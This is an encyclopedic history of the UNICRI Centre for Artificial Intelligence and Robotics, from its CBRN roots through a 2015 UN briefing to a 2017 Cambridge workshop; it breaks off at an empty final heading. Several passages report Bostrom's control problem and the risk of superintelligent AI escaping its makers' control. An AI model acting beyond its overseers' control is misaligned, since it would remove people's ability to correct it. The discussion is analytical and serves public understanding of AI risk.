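# Founding and early history of the UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics

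## UNICRI, its CBRN work and the start of its AI programme

The UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics is a small United Nations office in The Hague that works on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics for crime prevention, criminal justice and security. Its parent body, the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), founded it in September 2017 by signing a host agreement, a treaty with the Netherlands that gives the Centre its legal status there. The Centre grew out of an AI programme that UNICRI had started two or three years earlier, drawing on its older work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

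### The institute

UNICRI began as a research body on crime and delinquency. In July 1965 the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) passed a resolution on "social defence", then the term for preventing crime and treating offenders. According to UNICRI's history, Secretary-General U Thant established the institute by a bulletin in August 1967, the UN and Italy agreed on 15 January 1968 to put its headquarters in Rome, and U Thant inaugurated it in April 1969. The usual founding year, 1968, is the year of the agreement with Italy. ECOSOC also used 1968 in the resolution that adopted the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989).

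That resolution, of 24 May 1989, also gave the institute its present name; until then it had been the United Nations Social Defence Research Institute. The statute is still in force. UNICRI's *Mission and Statute* describes the institute's mandate under it as helping governments, international organisations and non-governmental organisations to write and carry out better policies on crime prevention and the administration of justice. UNICRI does this through research, training and advice. In its first two decades the institute studied subjects such as juvenile delinquency, prison riots and drug abuse, and in the 1990s it added environmental crime and corruption. On 1 May 2000 it moved to Turin, where it shares a campus with two UN training bodies.

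A Board of Trustees sets UNICRI's policies, approves its work programme and budget, and reports to ECOSOC through the UN's Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, seven members are eminent individuals who serve in a personal capacity for at most two five-year terms. The Secretary-General nominates them, the Commission selects them and ECOSOC endorses them. The other four members, who serve ex officio, are UNICRI's director and representatives of the Secretary-General, the UN Development Programme and Italy.

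UNICRI depends on voluntary contributions. In its summary for 2017, the year the Centre was founded, it stated that these had been its only funding and listed its main donors as Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Thailand, the United States, the European Commission and the European Union, along with several companies, foundations and international organisations. UNICRI (2025) described its finances in the same terms. The choice of trustees also takes this dependence into account, according to UNICRI's *ECOSOC* (2019), a notice on new board members. UNICRI can therefore take up a new subject only if a donor will pay for the work, and in the early 2010s the European Union was paying for work on CBRN.

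### The CBRN Centres of Excellence

CBRN risks include deliberate attacks, industrial accidents and natural outbreaks of disease. In May 2010 the EU launched the CBRN Centres of Excellence, an initiative to help countries outside its borders reduce these risks. The "centres" are networks of officials rather than laboratories, and are grouped around eight regional secretariats. Each partner government appoints a national focal point as its main contact, and a national team of experts from the relevant ministries and agencies.

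The EU provided €109 million for 2009–2013 and €130 million for 2014–2020, which made the initiative its largest civilian external security programme, according to the European Court of Auditors in *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). UNICRI named the European Commission and itself as the implementers, but the auditors described a complex structure in which the Commission's development department managed the initiative, the Commission's Joint Research Centre gave technical support, and UNICRI was one of several other participants. The work was still large for UNICRI, which in 2017 counted the centres in Abu Dhabi, Algiers, Amman, Manila, Nairobi, Rabat, Tashkent and Tbilisi as part of its network of offices. By October 2015, more than 50 countries in eight regions took part, from the Atlantic coast of Africa to South East Asia.

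The initiative's main product at national level is the CBRN National Action Plan, a document in which a country sets its priorities for reducing these risks. In the standard procedure, the national team first fills in a questionnaire from the Joint Research Centre about the country's laws and institutions. The team then bases the plan on the gaps this reveals, and the government adopts it. A plan is meant to get separate agencies, which may never have worked together, to agree on goals, divide up tasks and keep communicating. It also gives foreign donors a list of needs to choose from. The exercise is voluntary. Progress was slow, and by October 2017 only 18 of the 58 partner countries had a plan. A country that asked for a workshop waited 19 months on average.

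Georgia's government acted sooner than most, adopting a strategy on CBRN threats in February 2014. On 10 March 2015, the council that coordinates Georgian agencies in this field approved an action plan for 2015–2019. Georgian officials drafted the plan in workshops, with experts from UNICRI and the US government advising on request, according to UNICRI's *Official Approval of the Georgian CBRN National Action Plan* (2015). The plan contains 30 priorities and 118 specific measures.

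UNICRI called Georgia the first country to develop and adopt such a plan with its support. The European Court of Auditors called it "one of the first" and added that Georgia had not used the initiative's own questionnaire method. According to Georgia's Ministry of Internal Affairs, representatives of the Philippines, Morocco and Cambodia also presented their plans when Georgia presented its own at the UN in October 2014. UNICRI's claim is compatible with this if the other three plans had been written but not yet officially adopted.

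It is hard to say whether this work made anyone safer. The auditors concluded that the initiative had helped to reduce CBRN threats, but that its objectives were too vague and its indicators too poor for anyone to measure the improvement. UNICRI also gained a standing network of officials in dozens of countries and the support of Georgia's government, which was willing to organise meetings with it at UN headquarters, and the AI programme made use of both.

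### From CBRN to AI

UNICRI explained the connection in *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), its account of a side event that it and Georgia held at UN headquarters that October. A side event is a meeting held alongside a formal UN session that takes no decisions for it. Someone who wants to do harm with a radioactive source or a toxic chemical has to obtain the material and then get it to the target. UNICRI's concern was that autonomous systems might serve as "delivery mechanisms" for the second step.

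UNICRI inferred from this that the technology would have "considerable appeal" for terrorist organisations and other non-state actors interested in CBRN materials. If so, advances in AI and robotics could change the security problem that the action plans addressed. Governments would need to know what the machines could already do and what they might soon do. UNICRI called a comprehensive understanding the "critical first step" towards responsible development and the prevention of misuse, and it proposed to provide some of that understanding through a new programme that would rely on its CBRN expertise.

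*Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a later UNICRI web page, stated the premise about ignorance more bluntly. UNICRI asserted there that no dedicated international discussion of AI and robotics existed from the standpoint of law enforcement and national security, and that the questions remained "fringe issues". It cited no survey of officials or existing forums. The claim may well have been right, but UNICRI was offering to fill the gap it described.

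UNICRI's account of October 2015 also did not name any group that had tried to use an autonomous system in this way. Examples come instead from Irakli Beridze, who started the AI programme and later became head of the Centre. Before joining UNICRI, he was a special projects officer at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the treaty banning those weapons. He also undertook missions in "politically sensitive areas", according to *Irakli Beridze*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013, and Beridze's biographies mention that he received recognition in connection with the award. One of them, the Global Initiative's *Irakli Beridze*, describes his UN events as attempts to find "synergies" between traditional threats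 and the new risks of AI, which was also UNICRI's reasoning in October 2015.

Beridze's slides for a talk in The Hague, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (2016), list two incidents under the heading "New Risks?". The first was in Tokyo, where a small drone with traces of radioactive material was found on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's official residence and office on 22 April 2015. Yasuo Yamamoto, a 40-year-old opponent of nuclear power, turned himself in and told police that the drone had been on the roof for nearly two weeks before anyone noticed it, according to Global Voices' *Amateur Cartoonist Lands Radioactive Drone on Japanese Prime Minister's House* (2015). The drone carried sand, probably contaminated with caesium, at levels that police considered too low to harm anyone, the BBC's *Japan radioactive drone* reported.

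The other incident was a series of night flights over French nuclear sites, which Beridze dated from October 2014 to February 2015. Press reports from that autumn confirm the start of the series. EDF, the state electricity company, reported drones over seven plants between 5 and 20 October and said they had not affected safety, according to DW's *France investigates mystery drones over nuclear plants* (2014). Marine Link's *French Nuclear Plants in New Mystery Drone Overflights* (2014) reported flights over five plants in a single night at the end of the month. The Conversation's *Mystery drones are buzzing around French nuclear plants* gave a higher count of at least 13 facilities in October and described aircraft ranging from small models to machines about two metres in size. Nobody knew at the time who was flying them. Beridze added that the flights had led a British nuclear expert to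 warn of a serious risk of terrorist drone attacks on nuclear facilities in Britain.

The incidents were real, and they support part of UNICRI's argument. Drones could reach some of the best-guarded sites in two rich countries, and in Tokyo a non-state actor, a private citizen, had landed radioactive material on a government roof without being noticed. But the dose was harmless and the motive was protest, two facts that Beridze's slide left out, and the French drones are not reported to have carried anything dangerous.

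The larger gap concerns AI, since none of these reports attributes the flights to an autonomous system. Yamamoto piloted his drone himself, and the smaller models in France would have needed an operator nearby. Autonomy would matter to an attacker because it could remove the need for a pilot close to the target, who might be caught, or for a radio link, which might be jammed. Neither incident provides evidence about autonomous attacks, so they support a concern about drones but not one about AI. Beridze conceded in *UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an article for Diplomat Magazine written after the General Assembly session of autumn 2018, that the use of these technologies in crime and terrorism had "yet to be substantially identified". By then he was arguing from the need to prepare, which is easier to defend than an argument from past cases.

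In the same 2016 slides, Beridze also suggested that robots could benefit CBRN work by carrying out inspections in places too contaminated, hostile or hard to reach for OPCW staff. UNICRI came to refer to the "risk-benefit duality" of AI and robotics, a phrase it repeats in its descriptions of the Centre.

### The dispute over the starting date

UNICRI has given two different years for the start of the programme, so it is unclear whether the drone cases could have prompted it. The Tokyo drone, for instance, came too late if the programme began in 2014 or early 2015.

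Sources disagree on whether the AI programme was launched in 2014 or 2015. In his slides of November 2016, Beridze wrote that it had been "launched in 2015", but ten months later UNICRI (2017) gave the year as 2014 in its release on the host agreement. The later web page on the Centre gives "early 2015", while Beridze's article in Diplomat Magazine gives 2014. An International Telecommunication Union (ITU) biography written while Beridze was still setting up the Centre has him running the programme since 2015, but ITU's *Irakli Beridze, UNICRI*, written once he was the Centre's head, has him running it since 2014. The two years are hard to explain as the start of planning and the public launch, because UNICRI and Beridze used the verb "launched" with both.

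Documents from the time suggest, though not decisively, that the programme began in 2015. In October 2014 UNICRI and Georgia held an event at the UN on National Action Plans and "the Challenges of International Security". UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* (2014) does not mention AI. They held another event there a year later under almost the same title, with "the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence" added at the end. UNICRI's trustees met in November 2014 and decided on a report to ECOSOC about the institute's work. The headings in UNICRI's *Board of Trustees Report to Economic and Social Council* range from counterfeiting to maritime piracy, and none names AI or robotics, though a new programme could have fitted under "New initiatives and partnerships".

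UNICRI was still calling the programme "new" in October 2015, and the oldest dated entry in its online list of AI items is the side event of 7 October 2015. This is good evidence that the programme had little public presence before 2015. Work could still have begun inside the institute during 2014, since a small programme can run for months without an event or a publication. A budget line or a board decision from either year might settle the start date, but neither UNICRI nor Beridze cited one when giving the date.

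## The briefing on AI at UN headquarters, 7 October 2015

The AI programme made its first known public appearance on 7 October 2015, at a side event at UN headquarters in New York during the 70th session of the General Assembly. The event, titled "CBRN National Action Plans: Rising to the Challenges of International Security and the ...", dealt first with the action plans and then with AI.

UNICRI counted 130 participants from more than 65 countries, about a third of the UN's membership. The AI part came late, starting almost 1 hour and 50 minutes into the UN's recording, according to UNICRI's page on the Centre. UNICRI published no separate count for that part, so it is unclear how many of the 130 stayed to hear it.

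### Organisers and speakers

Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event in cooperation with UNICRI. *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), a news item from the Oxford Martin School, the part of Oxford University where one of the speakers worked, lists the same organisers. Neither account mentions the Netherlands, nor does the press coverage. The Dutch mission co-convened a later event on AI at UN headquarters with Georgia, UNICRI and others in April 2019, according to UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019).

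The organisers of the 2015 AI briefing invited two academics, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and had recently published *Superintelligence*. The previous year's event had opened with officials instead. UNICRI's *The Government of Georgia presented the CBRN National Action Plans* (2014) lists Georgia's ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, its deputy interior minister and an EU official responsible for disarmament among the opening speakers.

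The Future of Humanity Institute said the two men led a briefing on the current and probable future capabilities of AI and autonomous robots. UNICRI described the briefing in nearly the same words but did not name the speakers. Beridze named them in his slides a year later, under a heading about discussing emerging technologies with academia.

### What Tegmark and Bostrom argued

Tegmark spoke first. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015), a short post with a link to the recording, lists his talk as starting at 1:54:40 and Bostrom's at 2:14:30, so Tegmark had about twenty minutes.

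The fullest report of the talks is an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Gizmodo reported that both speakers thought AI could transform society for the better and asked how it might quickly get out of control. It quoted Tegmark from a 2014 article rather than from his talk. He had written the article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it criticised complacency about very intelligent machines. The four argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

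Tegmark's essays from those months explain some of his position, but they don't record what he told the delegates. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that the interesting question about AI was what people do about it, rather than what they think about it. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it.

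Bostrom spoke about superintelligence, which Gizmodo defined as AI whose capabilities greatly exceed those of humans. The word usually implies breadth as well. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from a research group in the same field, cited Bostrom's book for the idea and described such a system as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". By that standard, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. Breadth matters to the argument about danger because humans came to dominate other species by using general intelligence to invent tools and strategies, and a superintelligent system could presumably invent its own.

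This leads to what Bostrom calls the control problem, the problem of making sure that such a system does what its makers intend. He told the meeting that several solutions come to mind at once and turn out to fail on closer inspection, and that the problem was still open. It also has a deadline, since the control mechanisms have to exist before anyone builds the system they are for. He made three proposals:

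- Researchers should establish a field devoted to the technical foundations of control, and it should recruit first-rate mathematicians and computer scientists.
- People working on AI safety should collaborate closely with the people developing AI.
- Everyone involved in long-range AI projects should adopt a "common good principle", under which they would develop superintelligence for the benefit of humanity and not only for individuals or companies.

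Bostrom also told the delegates that superintelligence was an existential risk. He defines this as a risk that could either bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or permanently and drastically ruin its potential for "desirable future development". Under the second condition, a collapse of civilisation could count even if people survived, as long as recovery was impossible, but a war that killed millions would not count if humanity eventually rebuilt.

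The word "desirable" leaves the definition open to dispute. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on its possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites critics of Bostrom's own picture of a desirable future. They think it owes much to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and that most people alive today would not share it. The objection applies only to futures in which humanity survives, since extinction counts as an existential catastrophe on any reading of the definition.

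### Natural and human-made risks

Bostrom said that "all the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category", meaning that human activity causes them. Humans had survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but this century they would introduce entirely new things into the world, and most of the plausible threats involved technologies that did not exist yet.

The part about nature is well supported. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) later used the survival of the species to estimate how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could be. If that chance is *p* in every year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, the minimum age of *Homo sapiens*, is (1 − *p*)^200,000. With *p* at 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long is less than one in a million, so a yearly risk that high is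 almost impossible to reconcile with human survival. With *p* at 1 in 87,000, it is about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower. The longer history of the genus *Homo* brings the likely limit below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

The two speakers had themselves raised a well-known objection to this kind of reasoning. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however common disasters are, so long survival can give a false sense of security. They tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets. If catastrophes that destroy planets were frequent, observers should expect to find themselves on a planet that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. From this they derived an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years. *Comments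 on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply by another physicist, rejects the derivation as a fundamental error and argues that the Earth's formation date provides no information about the rate.

Bostrom's claim at the UN does not need that derivation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the same bias and judged it unlikely to affect their limits, which also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and the typical lifespans of early human species. Those comparisons are useful because people can find the fossils of species that died out. There is also direct evidence for some hazards. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century.

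The asteroid strikes that humans have survived were much smaller than the one that struck 66 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. The past may also be a poor guide to how vulnerable people are now. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, has cautioned that estimates based on past survival leave out the fragility of modern civilisation. An eruption might do far more damage to cities that depend on global supplies of food and power than to scattered bands of hunters, who could live through it. Even so, killing everyone would take much more than a collapse of trade.

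The argument is weaker on technology. Humanity's long record of surviving earthquakes shows that they are unlikely to end humanity, but it shows nothing either way about machines that nobody has built. The lack of a record for such machines removes one reason to think they are safe, but it isn't evidence that they are dangerous. That claim needs a separate argument, and Bostrom's was the control problem.

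Bostrom's claim that human-made risks are larger than natural ones is easy to support. If natural extinction has a chance of 1 in 8,700 or less per century, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from all technologies together would make him right, and many people who think him too gloomy would accept that figure. But showing that the risk is large enough to deserve governments' attention requires some idea of its actual size.

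The evidence for that is mostly expert opinion. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2019 study, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with one in ten from AI alone. In an informal survey that Bostrom and a colleague ran in 2008, specialists put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. In a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. ÓhÉigeartaigh regards estimates like Ord's as partly guesswork, and other critics consider some of them too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction from natural causes is extremely unlikely and that the risk from human activity is far more uncertain, which supports Bostrom's comparison more than it supports any particular estimate.

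### Misuse and loss of control

UNICRI had organised the briefing with a different danger in mind, that terrorists or other non-state actors might use autonomous systems to deliver CBRN materials. In that scenario the machine does what a malicious user wants, whereas in Bostrom's it escapes its makers' control even though they may have good intentions. Tegmark and his co-authors had made nearly the same distinction in their 2014 article, between who controls AI and whether anyone can control it.

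The two dangers need different remedies. Police and customs officers can try to keep dangerous materials and machines away from people who would misuse them, but this does little to stop a respectable laboratory from building a system it cannot control. Solving the control problem would not stop terrorists, because they would want a drone that reliably follows instructions.

Cindy Smith, UNICRI's director, addressed the first concern in terms that would have suited a meeting about CBRN materials alone. She said that progress had created opportunities which people could use wisely or improperly, and that there was a "collective responsibility to prevent the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". She argued that because the threats crossed borders, no country or region could keep itself safe alone, and governments had to look abroad to protect their own citizens. She recommended a common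 vision of security and the sharing of knowledge and expertise.

UNICRI's published account does not mention superintelligence or existential risk, but it says that UNICRI's "new programme" would prompt people to consider the risks of "present-day and potential future" AI and robotics, a phrase broad enough to cover Bostrom's subject. Existential risk came up again in Beridze's slides of November 2016, where he followed the drone incidents in Tokyo and France with a slide headed "An Existential Risk?". He left the question open.

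Others were raising a third concern at the UN, about weapons that choose their own targets. Croatia had sponsored a side event on fully autonomous weapons in October 2014, where the Nobel Peace laureate Jody Williams spoke, according to CNAS's *UN Side Meeting in New York on Autonomous Weapons* (2014). So the briefing by Tegmark and Bostrom was not the first at UN headquarters on the dangers of intelligent machines, and UNICRI's later description of the security questions as "fringe issues" is more accurate for police work than for disarmament. Less than two weeks after the briefing, campaigners against such weapons held another event there. Truthdig's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Warns U.N. of AI Threat* reports that they warned about "stupid AI", and that the computer scientist Toby Walsh thought some of the worrying technologies were at most a few years away. Gizmodo, by contrast, said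 that superintelligence might be decades away.

### Reception

Lifeboat Foundation's *Experts Warn UN Panel About the Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) reposted the opening of Gizmodo's article on 16 October, and SwissCognitive (2017) posted it again under the same title seventeen months later. The headline focused on superintelligence and made the occasion sound more official than it was, since the experts had spoken at a side event, not to a formal UN body. It also left out CBRN plans, the subject of the first part of the programme.

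Gizmodo also misdated the meeting to 14 October. UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both give 7 October, and on 12 October the Oxford Martin School wrote that the event had taken place "last week". Tegmark published his post about it on 14 October, which probably caused the mistake.

The news surprised some people who followed Bostrom's work. One online commenter was astonished at how quickly the subject had reached the "global elite". Another recalled Bostrom saying that policy could do little for AI safety at that stage, except perhaps provide more funding, and wondered why he had given the talk. Bostrom had indeed said in The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), an interview published that May, that it was premature to involve governments in international symposiums or treaties on the subject. He wanted talented people to work on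 the control problem and thought extra money would be well spent there.

Five months later he gave diplomats nearly the same advice. He again asked for mathematicians and computer scientists to research control, and his common good principle was aimed at the people running AI projects. Gizmodo did not report him calling for a treaty or a law. He had been willing to see governments act on other existential risks, and a meeting about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers was a reasonable place to discuss those.

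## From a programme to a planned centre, November 2015 to February 2017

In the sixteen months after the New York briefing, UNICRI's AI programme took part in five more events, three of them in The Hague. At the third event, in September 2016, UNICRI announced that it would open a permanent centre in The Hague.

### The first OPCW briefing, 30 November 2015

In 2015 UNICRI, the OPCW and The Hague Security Delta (HSD) organised a side event on autonomous systems and AI in The Hague, at the yearly conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements. HSD is a Dutch network of companies, public bodies and research institutions that work on security. About 80 delegates came, according to HSD's *HSD, OPCW and UNICRI Side-Track on Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

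Much of the discussion was about inspections. UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) reports that Hamid Ali Rao, the OPCW's deputy director-general, said autonomous machines could help to detect chemicals in areas too dangerous for inspectors. Carl Mayers, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, described progress towards smaller drones that act autonomously and work together. Norbert Stellaard, a professional drone pilot, explained how quickly drones can collect data for an inspection and asked what a terrorist could do with one.

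Niel Bowerman of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke on the same subject that Bostrom, the institute's director, had presented in New York. He acknowledged that there was much debate about how far off human-level AI was but argued, much as Bostrom had, that researchers need to solve the control problem before the "capability problem" of building such a system. UNICRI had left existential risk out of its account of the October briefing, but this time it reported that progress towards general or superintelligent AI "may even pose societal risks of an existential nature".

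Beridze spoke about the rapid spread of military robots and about UNICRI's plans. According to Hague Security Delta (HSD), UNICRI was already working on a "centre of expertise" on AI, ten months before it announced one. HSD did not report where the centre would be.

### A course for journalists, March 2016

UNICRI's next event was a course for journalists on 23 and 24 March 2016 at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch international relations research institute in The Hague. The course was part of UNICRI's existing training programme on journalism and public information. Participants came from nearly 30 countries and included staff of international organisations, according to UNICRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

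UNICRI reasoned that citizens and institutions depend on the media for a realistic picture of new technology. Hallie Siegel, one of the speakers and a former managing editor of the robotics site Robohub, complained that people tend to imagine "Terminator-style robots taking over the world". She wanted reporters to explain the economic, legal and political forces behind automation instead.

The course still covered the more dramatic dangers of AI. UNICRI's *Specialized course for media professionals on Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Robotics* (2016) lists sessions on keeping AI away from criminals and terrorists, human control over autonomous weapons, and safeguards against "a self-educating system developing inappropriately". Journalists also studied self-driving cars and how the press reports on AI.

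Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, told the participants that people were beginning to use robots in crime, though UNICRI's account gives no example. He called for regulation that would hold the humans behind a robot responsible without stifling innovation. The course ended with an hour of public debate, which representatives of the OPCW and of Europol, the EU's police agency, attended.

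The programme drew on a small circle of experts at this stage. UNICRI named seven featured speakers at Clingendael, and five of them, including Beridze, had also spoken at the OPCW event in November.

### The announcement of 29 September 2016

UNICRI announced the Centre in New York during the 71st session of the General Assembly, at an EU-funded side event on CBRN risks and terrorism. UNICRI organised the event with the UN Group of Friends of CBRN Risk Mitigation and Security Governance, an informal group of states that Georgia, Morocco and the Philippines had founded. The group's chair, Georgia's ambassador Kaha Imnadze, had already spoken in December 2015 of "enhancing international awareness" of what AI and autonomous robots could do, according to Beridze's slides.

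According to UNICRI's *The UN Group of Friends on Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN)* (2016), more than 120 delegates attended the meeting. A panel discussed AI, very small drones, biological security and cybersecurity. Landon Downs represented the private sector. He was president of 1QBit, a quantum computing software company that later became a partner of the Centre. UNICRI's written account does not summarise his remarks, but it links to a video of the meeting.

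In its account of the event, UNICRI repeated almost word for word its argument from the previous October that autonomous systems would appeal to terrorists as a way to deliver CBRN materials. The event produced firmer evidence about the materials. Spain's deputy representative spoke for the committee that oversees Security Council resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery from terrorists. In *CBRN Risk Mitigation in the Context of Combatting Terrorism*, Gonzalez (2016) stated that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons in Iraq and was developing improvised devices, but he did not connect the group with autonomous systems.

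At the same event Cindy Smith, UNICRI's director, announced that UNICRI was setting up a centre on AI and robotics in The Hague, the first in the UN system. UNICRI's early web page on the Centre quotes her as saying that it aimed to "enhance understanding of the risk-benefit duality of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics". It would do this by improving coordination, collecting and spreading knowledge, and raising awareness. Smith expected policy makers and others to learn more about the risks and benefits, and to start discussing the risks and possible solutions "in an appropriate and balanced manner".

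It was one of three initiatives that UNICRI announced that afternoon. The others were a centre in Geneva to work with industry on security technology and an agreement with the FBI on biotechnology. Beridze's slides and the list of events on the early web page date the meeting to October, but UNICRI's *High-level Side Event on CBRN Risk Mitigation* (2016) and the printed text of Gonzalez's remarks give 29 September.

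### What "risk-benefit duality" means

The phrase resembles "dual use", an arms control term for goods with both peaceful and military uses, such as many industrial chemicals. The provisional title of Beridze's talk at the first OPCW briefing included "Dual Use", according to Hague Security Delta's preliminary programme, *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015).

UNICRI's phrase covers more than dual use, which concerns what happens when the wrong people get hold of something. UNICRI's later page about the Centre also lists harms that could follow when the police use AI, such as biased algorithms, decisions that nobody can explain and violations of privacy. It includes the fear that automation could put many people out of work and so lead to unrest and crime. The benefits it lists include robots that deal with bomb threats and software that analyses information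 about terrorist networks.

By adopting the phrase, UNICRI committed the Centre to studying both sides and informing governments about them. The Centre could hardly campaign for a ban on police robots, for instance, or promote them as a manufacturer would. But UNICRI did not commit it to any view on how large a particular risk is, or on which uses governments should forbid. This vagueness probably helped a small office that needed many governments to cooperate. It also makes success hard to judge, since the promised results were better understanding and more discussion. An even-handed presentation can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side, as it may for some uses of AI.

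Smith leaned slightly towards protecting innovation. In a statement for the next event, quoted in UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), she called it "absolutely critical not to suppress innovation", but added that societies had to be ready for what was coming.

### The second OPCW briefing and the programme's goals

UNICRI and the OPCW held that event on 28 November 2016, again during the yearly conference in The Hague. AI was now only part of the subject, alongside big data and mobile devices. The organisers hoped that portable sensors would let inspectors collect and analyse data on the spot and help them document who had handled each piece of evidence. They also worried about cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

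OPCW's *Emerging Technologies and the CWC* (2016), the programme for the two-hour meeting, lists a robot demonstration straight after the opening remarks. A specialist from the International Atomic Energy Agency was to speak on wearable devices in nuclear inspections, and a Dutch forensic scientist was to present a set of tools for investigating CBRN incidents. Downs was on the programme again, as was a Dutch police commissioner who would explain how big data helps detect organised crime. No talk was specifically about existential risk, and in the surviving material the subject appears only on the slide where Beridze posed it as a question.

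Beridze had ten minutes. His slides are nevertheless the fullest early statement of what the programme was for. He began with the growth of military robotics, from a few drones and no ground robots in 2003 to tens of thousands of each in 2016, figures for which the slides cite no source. He then turned to benefits, and gave four examples of how AI could serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that governments had set for 2030. It could help small producers find markets, predict outbreaks of disease, design individual learning plans for students and analyse information during disasters. After the drone incidents in Tokyo and France, he listed three goals for the programme:

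- to develop an international infrastructure for identifying and understanding risks and benefits;
- to help technical experts, policy makers, companies and academics discuss them;
- to develop international and national approaches that minimise the risks and maximise the benefits.

The third goal is the most ambitious and the least clear. A government usually cannot get the full benefit of a technology and also avoid all its harms. For example, the surest way to avoid harm from a police drone is not to fly it, which also gives up its benefits. Any real policy therefore has to trade one against the other, and Beridze did not explain how.

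He described the Centre's task more modestly, as informing policy makers so that "any resulting policies are balanced", which leaves the decision to them. UNICRI's planned activities for the Centre fit this description better than they fit the third goal. Most were ways to gather or pass on knowledge: a risk assessment, a survey of the people and organisations involved, training, conferences, expert meetings and workshops for policy makers.

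### The Cambridge workshop, February 2017

The last event before the host agreement was at the University of Cambridge on 6 and 7 February 2017. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, part of the university's business school, hosted it for journalists, academics and people from companies and international organisations. They came from 20 countries, according to UNICRI's *Understanding the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017).

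UNICRI's report on the workshop, *The Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, is far more detailed than its short accounts of the earlier events. Sharkey discussed weapons that were "edging toward full autonomy", such as the Russian T-14 Armata tank and the American X-47B unmanned combat aircraft. He explained that such systems have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, which the laws of war require attackers to do. Governments had been discussing the problem at the UN since 2014, but progress was slow.

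He also saw the technology spreading to the police, which brought the discussion closer to UNICRI's field. His examples were a drone that carries pepper spray for crowd control and another that delivers electric shocks. Sharkey granted that these machines keep officers out of danger, but he worried that they could dehumanise violence and change the nature of policing. He also criticised the training of engineers for teaching them much less about their duties to society than about their duties to clients.

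Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British barrister at the University of Texas, raised a similar problem about predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. She said it might save lives but could also seriously damage civil liberties. She wondered whether people might one day have to challenge the purpose of innovation or slow it through regulation. *The Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* adds that governments were not considering this because their policies aimed at economic gain. Ten weeks earlier, Smith had warned against suppressing innovation. The two positions are compatible if someone decides which uses are harmful and regulation slows only those.

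Daniel Ralph, the academic director of the host centre, spoke about cyber risk and asked who is responsible for it. Private companies run much of the infrastructure that everyone depends on, governments regulate it, and customers and other businesses suffer when it fails. He called this the "triangle of pain" and thought it was getting worse as sectors such as energy and transport came to depend more on each other.

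UNICRI gave a platform to speakers with different views of where the danger lies and did not choose between them. Sharkey told UNICRI that AI development "is not posing any threat" and that the threat comes from how humans apply it. Kyle Scott of the Future of Humanity Institute led a session on long-term issues on the second day, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Risks and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017). His institute was known for the opposite concern, loss of control.

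### Why The Hague?

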